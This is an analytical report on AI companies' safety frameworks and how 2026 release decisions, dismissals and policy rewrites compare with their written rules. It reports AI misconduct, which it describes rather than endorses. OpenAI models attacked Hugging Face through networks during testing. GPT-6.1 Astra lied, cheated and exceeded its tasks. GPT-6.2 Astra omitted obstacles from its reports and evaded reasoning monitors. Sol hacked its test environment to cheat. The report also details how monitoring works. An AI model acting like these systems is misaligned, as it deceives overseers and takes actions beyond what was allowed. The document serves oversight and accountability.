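OpenAI directs employees to its Raising Concerns Policy and promises to track and investigate reports that it may have broken the Preparedness Framework, and to correct any breach it confirms. The framework also covers concerns about how the company implements it, which helps because an employee may think a procedure is dangerously weak without being able to point to a broken rule. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. However, in the framework's passage on breaches, OpenAI does not promise that reports will reach the board.

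Microsoft employees can raise concerns about the company's framework through its existing channels, anonymously if they wish. It is not known whether Google DeepMind has similar channels for its own framework.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's version of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company then added no security protocols.

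The newspaper saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are better supported than most anonymous accounts. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the employees' accounts. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some AI development, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Having internal channels doesn't answer the complaint, because these employees had already reached top executives.

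The chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model is compatible with the employees' account. Executives could have read the emails, decided that the models were too weak to cause serious trouble and put the schedule first. The emails make it harder to claim that nobody had thought about the lack of monitoring. But they don't prove that more monitoring would have prevented the attack, since staff would still have had to recognise what they saw and stop the test.

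That second problem arose at OpenAI. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own technical report. The information reached people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they misjudged it, so better reporting channels would not have helped. A rule requiring a pause after such an alert might have, and OpenAI has since adopted one for likely breaches of critical security boundaries.

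### The three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not disclosed the specific violations.

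The researchers dispute this account in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model to the press and deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also warn that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out the reasons each has given:

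- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, which he describes as his job.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT staff never completed her request to remove it.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

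The public evidence does not settle which side is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone, including a safety researcher, for mishandling confidential information, and may have legal reasons to keep the details private. But OpenAI's statements are too general to test the researchers' more specific accounts. Wang's explanation suggests that at least one allegation, about email access, had some factual basis, but it leaves open whether the access was misconduct. The timing, about five weeks after METR published its report, is suggestive at most.

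OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without publishing personnel files. A board committee or an outside lawyer could compare the written grounds with the evidence and say publicly whether they justified dismissal and whether any of the conduct was part of an authorised exchange with METR. The second question matters for commitment VIII, on the role of outsiders, because employees who do not know what they may share with an evaluator will probably share too little. The company can then appear open to scrutiny while the evaluator learns less.

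### Whether a named officer or committee changes the outcome

Companies present officers and committees as evidence that safety can affect a release. Supporting that claim would require a record of what the company planned before the review, what the officer or committee recommended, who made the final decision and what happened afterwards. The most convincing evidence would be a case where the company gave up something it wanted, such as a launch date, because of the recommendation. A list of approvals is not enough to show influence, because a committee that approves every plan might be very good at keeping bad plans from reaching it or might have no influence at all.

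OpenAI should have such records, because it promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. In a letter on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, and whether the board or company had rejected or failed to implement any of the committee's recommendations. A full answer would come close to the evidence needed here, but no list of such recommendations appears to be public.

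OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities only the night before announcing it, after several days of evaluations. This speed suggests that test results could reach people with authority quickly. The company also paused the release of GPT-6.1, as 杨 notes, so someone at OpenAI could stop a launch. Neither event shows whether the advisory group persuaded reluctant executives or agreed with a decision they had already made.

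The July attack is a harder case for the committee. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved may have reached a level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. Assessing whether they did is the Safety Advisory Group's job, so its records should show when it considered the matter and what it recommended. Those records would be useful even if the group concluded the experts were wrong.

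The committee may also have been poorly placed to prevent the attack, because it mainly decides on capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs, whereas this failure occurred while staff were running a test. According to 杨, OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions. A reader of the framework alone would have expected the important decisions to pass through the advisory group. Commitment VI should therefore cover whoever controls the test environment as well as whoever approves the release.

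Anthropic's rules would produce a somewhat better record. Its Risk Reports must discuss decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. About once a year, the company must also commission an outside review, which covers whether it followed the policy's main procedures but not the substance of its decisions. The review could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a model without showing whether the officer had ever refused one.

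It is not known whether the named officer or committee changes outcomes at either company. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that having the positions is not enough. The company had an advisory group, a board committee and a reporting policy when executives put the test schedule ahead of the employees' warning. The White House accord requires companies to have board committees and safety teams, which makes it more important to find out what these bodies do. A company could publish how many of its advisers' recommendations its leaders accepted, changed and rejected each year, with a short reason for each rejection. Even without technical details, this would give the public its first direct evidence of whether the advisers have any influence.

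## Checking release decisions against the written rules

Advice given inside a company leaves little public evidence, but a release has a date and usually a system card, which readers can compare with the company's framework. The comparison shows whether the company followed its own rule, found a way around it, or held back a release when no rule required it to.

### How to read a system card

A reader checking a release decision needs the framework that was in force on the day of the release, because a later version may contain a threshold that did not exist when executives approved the model. Sometimes two documents apply. OpenAI describes its practices in both the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so the reader also needs to know which document contains the commitment being checked.

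A model's card can change after release. On 29 September 2026, almost four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously may carry risks that a chatbot does not. The Preparedness Framework calls for a fresh assessment when new conditions of use make the old one inapplicable. Anyone citing a card should therefore give the version's date and check that it covers the product people are using.

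The reader then needs five facts. The table shows what they might look like for the biology model from earlier sections.

| What to find | Where to look | Entry for the biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Framework | Meaningful help to a novice in making a weapon |
| Test result | Card | 70% on the virology questions; the company had set 60% as the warning score |
| Safeguard | Card | A filter that testers beat in three of 100 attempts; the company's limit was one |
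| Decision-maker | Framework, sometimes the card | Chief executive, on a dated recommendation from the safety committee |
| Timing | Card and launch announcement | Tests ended on 1 May; release and card on 10 May |

This company documented everything on time and still broke its own rule on the filter.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish several of these facts for major deployments: the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category, its reasons for releasing the model and, for models above the High threshold, information about safeguards. It may summarise or redact this information, and it does not promise to name who made the release decision. When it introduced the framework, OpenAI also said it would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", so it is easy to spot when a system card is late.

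A system card's table of contents can show where a company put its effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 28 pages on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, including a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and less than a page on internal deployment. Length is a crude measure, but readers interested in what happened before the launch will need other documents.

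### Claude Opus 4 and an inconclusive test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

In one test, Anthropic compared the plans of people who had the model's help with those of people who had only the internet. The plans made with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model.

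Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, and then check whether the model also needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic did both for Opus 4 and concluded that the model did not need that next level. It called treating the model this way precautionary, which fairly describes what it knew, but the policy did not allow it to launch the model under the old standard.

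The safeguards were in place at launch. They included the filters Anthropic had planned and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Under the policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic revised the policy and narrowed the range of insiders against whom ASL-3 security had to protect the weights. A reader who used the previous version would hold Anthropic to a stricter security promise than the one in force on 22 May. Although Anthropic followed its rule for uncertain results, it had just relaxed part of what the rule required. The revision does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the older standard, but it makes the case less impressive on security than on misuse.

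### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. Google published the model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail, and Google expanded it on 28 April.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about outside testing, and asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

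Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, had answered the first complaint for Google in April. She said the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. In response to the letter, Google said it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined its models.

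Google has a reasonable defence, because it is hard to show from the documents alone that it broke a specific rule. Its framework at the time required an approved safety case before "general availability", and only for models at a critical level. The companies at Seoul promised to report publicly on what their models can do, but they set no deadline for each report and did not define deployment.

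The critics are right about the purpose of the documents. Calling a model experimental does not reduce the access it gives to someone who wants to misuse it, and outsiders can't question a safety judgement they haven't seen. When Google later reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in detail, it disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, although not the critical level. That finding called for faster work on safeguards. It did not mean the release was dangerous, but the public should have had this information from the first day.

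Other companies have had similar gaps, including xAI with Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI and Google both relied on labels they had chosen themselves. A rule that applies from the first day anyone outside the company can use a model would remove most of that freedom, while still allowing an exception for a few testers under contract.

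### Claude Mythos Preview and a restriction without a rule

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first.

No written rule appears to have required this release decision. Anthropic stated in the system card that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. The policy's thresholds dealt mainly with weapons and automated AI research, and none made access depend on a model's hacking ability.

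On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to make such models widely available once it had suitable safeguards, so the release was consistent with its plan. But it had not written down how well the safeguards had to work, so nobody outside the company could tell in May whether it was close to meeting the condition, or in June whether it had met it.

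The restriction was costly and probably sensible, but it also shows that the framework is incomplete. A danger serious enough to keep a finished model from most customers should have a threshold under commitment II.

A lab may also restrict a launch for reasons outside its written rules. According to the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked for one. OpenAI rated the models in that family High for cybersecurity, and its framework already required safeguards at that level, so someone who saw only the restricted access might wrongly credit the framework with the decision.

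### Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's Astra provides the fullest evidence on commitment IV because the company's framework explicitly required it to stop development in some cases. As with biology, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model that was Critical for cybersecurity, but only until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A separate provision required the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. Models that OpenAI forecast would become Critical also needed extra protection.

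When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. It said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

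Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework did require extra safeguards, even for a model only forecast to reach the Critical threshold, but it is less clear whether it also required a complete halt. OpenAI had previously treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, Astra was Critical from 7 August, and all further development should have stopped until the standards existed.

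OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the standards. On 18 August, it wrote that it had defined stronger requirements for its research systems and started to put them in place, but it did not say when it had finished defining them. We therefore can't tell from the public record whether the partial pause was enough.

### The training pause and the largest run

Both the July attack on Hugging Face and the finding about Astra contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down, and their effects are easy to confuse.

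OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave both events as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, added that the pause had followed the July incident and covered some of Astra's training. The pause therefore seems to have been a response to an accident, and probably not to the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That description fits the restrictions of 7 August better than the two-week pause.

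The framework did not clearly require the two-week pause. It required a halt only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models High, so by its own assessment OpenAI did more than the rule required. Outside experts thought the models involved in the incident might have reached Critical, in which case OpenAI should have paused sooner.

The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it trained on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

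Four days after the restart, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The held-back runs were for future versions of Astra, so they look like the "further development" that the framework required the company to halt. The restart was permissible only if OpenAI had by then specified an adequate standard. OpenAI says it had met its new requirements, but it had not published a standard for Critical models that outsiders could have used to check. The framework's appendix covers safeguards only for the High level.

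### What the monitoring cost

The new monitoring is one of the few safeguards for which a company has disclosed the computing overhead. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and can examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though it varies a lot between tasks.

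Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If running the monitored models takes 40% of a company's research computing, monitoring at 20% of that would add 8% to the original total. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing the rule covers, so outsiders can't calculate the real figure.

OpenAI also had to rebuild its research systems, and it wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which is useful evidence of how it set its priorities under pressure, although only the company has described it.

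The monitoring also involves a delay, which the 20% figure does not measure. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to check a serious alert. If both steps take the full time, a model could continue for an hour before anyone pauses it. For released models, OpenAI has added monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically, which matters more when a system works much faster than the people overseeing it.

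### From the Critical designation to the release

*Path to Astra* gives strong evidence for the Critical level. OpenAI reports that in the expert tests on a browser and an operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These results closely match the framework's description of the threshold, so the designation did not depend on a saturated benchmark alone.

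The evidence for the safeguards is harder to judge. OpenAI identified two dangers for the safeguards to address: attackers using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in 12 for filters and account monitoring to catch.

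Under the framework, OpenAI sets a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. *Path to Astra* reports the 91.5% figure but not the required level. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough for release. A reader can see that Astra did much better than Sol, but can't tell whether it met the required level.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests according to *Path to Astra* and in 48% according to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Both documents report that Astra never tried to. They may describe different versions of the test, so anyone quoting the improvement should say which figure for Sol they used.

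InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) highlights a substantial decline, reported in the system card, in how well people can monitor Astra's chain of thought. This weakens the case for the safeguards, because OpenAI's protection against unauthorised actions relies partly on reading that reasoning. OpenAI's monitors also look at what the model does, so they still have some use, but the company was relying on a safeguard that was getting weaker. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result with the release.

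On 3 September, OpenAI published the card and gave the first organisations access to the model. It planned to open the model to paying users over the following days. This was a good order because most users got the model after the evidence was public, unlike the first users of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI also kept the most advanced hacking abilities from most customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would have them at first. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the limit probably reduced its early sales. The framework required OpenAI to make the release safe enough but let the company choose how, and it lists access for trusted users as one way of reducing risk.

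The record is weakest on who made the release decision. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient. It did not name the person who decided or report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

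Beaumont describes this as a delay, but Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. A different version came out instead.

"The bar" is difficult to find in the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to limit the risk of severe harm from a misaligned model, but the company can show it has done so in several ways, including monitoring and restricted permissions. A model could do badly on honesty tests and still pass if other safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI had raised its alignment requirements over the summer but had not published a pass mark for them. The decision more likely came from these newer requirements.

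OpenAI gave up the planned launch of a more capable model a few weeks before the date, which is strong evidence that safety results could change what the company did. It announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had an obvious reason to look responsible. That may have affected how OpenAI presented the decision, but it does not explain why a company would discard a finished product.

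Outsiders have little to examine about the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a sibling model that passed its tests, and includes tests of whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Nothing comparable appears to be public for GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its tests, so readers must rely on statements and leaks.

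GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model was Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The April 2025 framework requires only strong security controls for High self-improvement capability, so OpenAI's additional monitoring and alignment checks went beyond its requirements.

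The alignment results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High but doubts that the company's precautions would be enough if they were badly needed.

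OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have fixed the faults, or it may have accepted a somewhat different balance between persistence and restraint. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard.

The table compares OpenAI's main steps with the framework of April 2025.

| Step in 2026 | Did the framework require it? |
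|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the July incident | No, on OpenAI's own rating of the models involved |
| Stricter controls on Astra from 7 August | Yes, at least from the time OpenAI forecast the Critical level |
| Pausing only the Astra work that did not meet them | Unclear; a full halt was due if Astra counted as Critical and the standards were unfinished |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Probably, on the same condition |
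| Monitoring all training and tests with tools for models as capable as Sol | No; the framework required safeguards but not this coverage |
| Limiting access to Astra's hacking abilities | It required a sufficiently safe release and allowed this method |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Not clearly; the alignment bar was not in the framework |
| Publishing test results and safeguards with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |

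### Why some gates held

Opus 4 is the clearest example of an evaluation gate that worked, because Anthropic had written a rule for inconclusive results before it knew which model would produce one or how much following the rule would cost. OpenAI had no such rule for Critical models and had to decide in August 2026, with a valuable model already in training. It acted cautiously, but a company in more financial trouble might have interpreted the same text differently.

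A company can most easily use timing to get around a safety requirement when it controls the event that triggers the requirement. Without breaking a promise, Google could call a public release experimental, and OpenAI could end a halt by specifying standards that nobody else had seen. Tying the trigger to something outsiders can observe, such as the first public access to a model or the publication of the missing standard, would close this gap without requiring better science.

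The value of the restraint shown with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. In both cases a company gave up revenue because of a danger that its framework handled badly or not at all, so strict obedience to the written rules would have been less safe. A company can respond to a surprise faster by using judgement than by relying on a policy. But it can also end voluntary restraint without announcing the change or explaining it under the Seoul commitments. The public also hears mainly about the restraint that companies choose to announce, so it cannot tell how often they considered holding a model back but released it anyway.

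The Astra case shows little connection to the Seoul commitments. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI repeatedly cites its own Preparedness Framework and never mentions Seoul. Commitment IV describes almost exactly the decision OpenAI faced, but its staff seem to have used the company's framework instead.

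## Comparing successive versions of a framework

Companies make release decisions under their own frameworks, so a company can drop a promise it made at Seoul by rewriting a single clause. Under the Seoul text, signatories may change their approach to the commitments as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. To check whether a company has dropped a promise, a reader has to compare two versions of its framework, promise by promise.

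### How to compare two versions

Comparing versions requires a dated copy of each. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. It also offers a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for every revision since May 2025 except version 3.0. That version, from February 2026, rewrote the whole policy and is the most important revision, but readers have to compare it with the previous one by hand.

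Matching clauses by what they do is safer than matching them by their headings. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework had a threshold called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". By version 3.4, Anthropic had renamed it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and kept almost the same definition. A word search would make it look as if Anthropic had removed one threshold and added another.

The analyst then marks each matched clause as added, removed, weakened, strengthened or changed to a recommendation. Suppose the maker of the biology model had promised not to release it if testers beat the filter more than once in 100 attempts. If the next version allows three successes, the clause has been weakened. If the next version reads "developers should not release a model whose filter fails more than once in 100 attempts", the number is the same, but the company has replaced its own promise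 with a recommendation to all developers.

Some edits need to be marked as both broadening and narrowing a threshold. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the higher biological threshold concerned weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 also covers damage comparable to COVID-19, so more models should meet the threshold. But it now requires that a model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, which may reduce the number that do.

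The last step is to find the company's reason for each change, which may not be stated prominently. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained the change in the changelog at the back of the policy, saying that capability thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. The summary on its website mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Anyone who read only the summary would have recorded the new promise as an addition, without knowing that it replaced an earlier one.

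### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. If models advanced faster than safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment until the safeguards caught up. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

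This promise always had an exception based on what others did. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

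Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments five months earlier, so it owed the public an explanation for the clause. The clause included one, that Anthropic would add little to the risk. But the changelog for version 2.0 lists what the company considered the most notable changes under eleven headings, and none of them mentions competitors.

Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to speed up AI research dramatically:

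- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

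Neither covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. In that case, the policy requires a Risk Report that compares Anthropic with its competitors and explains the benefits of continuing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse to approve a report that relies heavily on this comparison, but no written rule requires them to.

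The table follows the main clauses through the rewrite.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, with an exception for reckless competitors | Delay promised in two situations that depend on competitors | The same, and Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in others | Weakened, then slightly strengthened |
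| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Anthropic's own duty | A plan for Anthropic and a more demanding set of recommendations for the industry | The same | Partly moved to a recommendation |
| Uncertainty about the AI research threshold | Treat the model as over the threshold | Threshold applies once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it | Threshold applies once Anthropic determines that it has been met | Weakened |
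| Reporting on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Public Risk Reports every three to six months | The same, with the existence of each redaction disclosed | Strengthened |
| Outside review | Input from outside experts | Full review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | Also at the Trust's request | Strengthened |
| Future safety work | A public page that includes future plans | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals | The same | Strengthened |

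The row on uncertainty is more important than its place in the table suggests. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to launch Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025 even though its tests were inconclusive. Under the new wording, if nobody can tell whether a model has reached the AI research threshold, the threshold does not apply. Anthropic has kept the stronger safeguards for its biological thresholds, so the change mainly affects automated research.

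### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained the rewrite in the policy and in a long post on the same day. Its central argument, about collective action, is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

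In the post, Anthropic added three observations from two and a half years of using the policy:

- Capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
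- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade them to act, and uncertain results made a weak case.
- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company. RAND has described its top standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

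Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed.

Other parts of the explanation are weaker. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had required acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This overlooks an exception in version 2, which Anthropic could use only once a reckless competitor appeared. Version 3.0 removed the promise in advance, although Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen".

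The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold but warned that ruling this out was becoming difficult. The company therefore changed the rule shortly before it was likely to become burdensome. Anthropic openly says that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

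The company also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight, and the dates do not show that either was following Anthropic. Version 3.0 does well, though, on the Seoul test of publishing the change and the reasons for it. Anthropic announced the change and explained what had gone wrong, in much more detail than it gave for the wider exception in 2024.

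### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two new documents. One, the Risk Report, covers all publicly deployed models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. It must describe the dangers, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

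The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to more than 60 pages and discusses Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". It breaks the argument into numbered claims, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and lists ways the company could be wrong, including that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent. Outsiders can challenge the numbered claims one at a time, which is much harder to do with a general assurance in a system card.

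The report records Anthropic's reasons for a decision, but it does not set a level of risk at which the company must stop.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives each goal Anthropic has completed or significantly changed, with its original wording and target date, so readers can check whether the goal became easier.

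One of these goals, set in February 2026, was to find ways past Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. It built an automated attacking system, compared the system's results with those from bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

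This goal is good by the standard of the five questions because it has a date, a comparison group and a result. The result still needs checking because Anthropic graded itself, and because the comparison it describes used bounties against its biological weapons filters, while the goal also covered chemical weapons.

Other goals were easier to meet. Anthropic set a goal to "launch" ambitious security research projects and completed it by 2 April, less than two months later. A company can launch a project without achieving anything, so Anthropic deserves credit for then replacing the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

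### What later versions restored

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the general promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. As Anthropic said, this was also true of version 3.0, because a company can choose to pause whether or not its policy mentions it. The statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause puts some pressure on the company but does not oblige it to pause.

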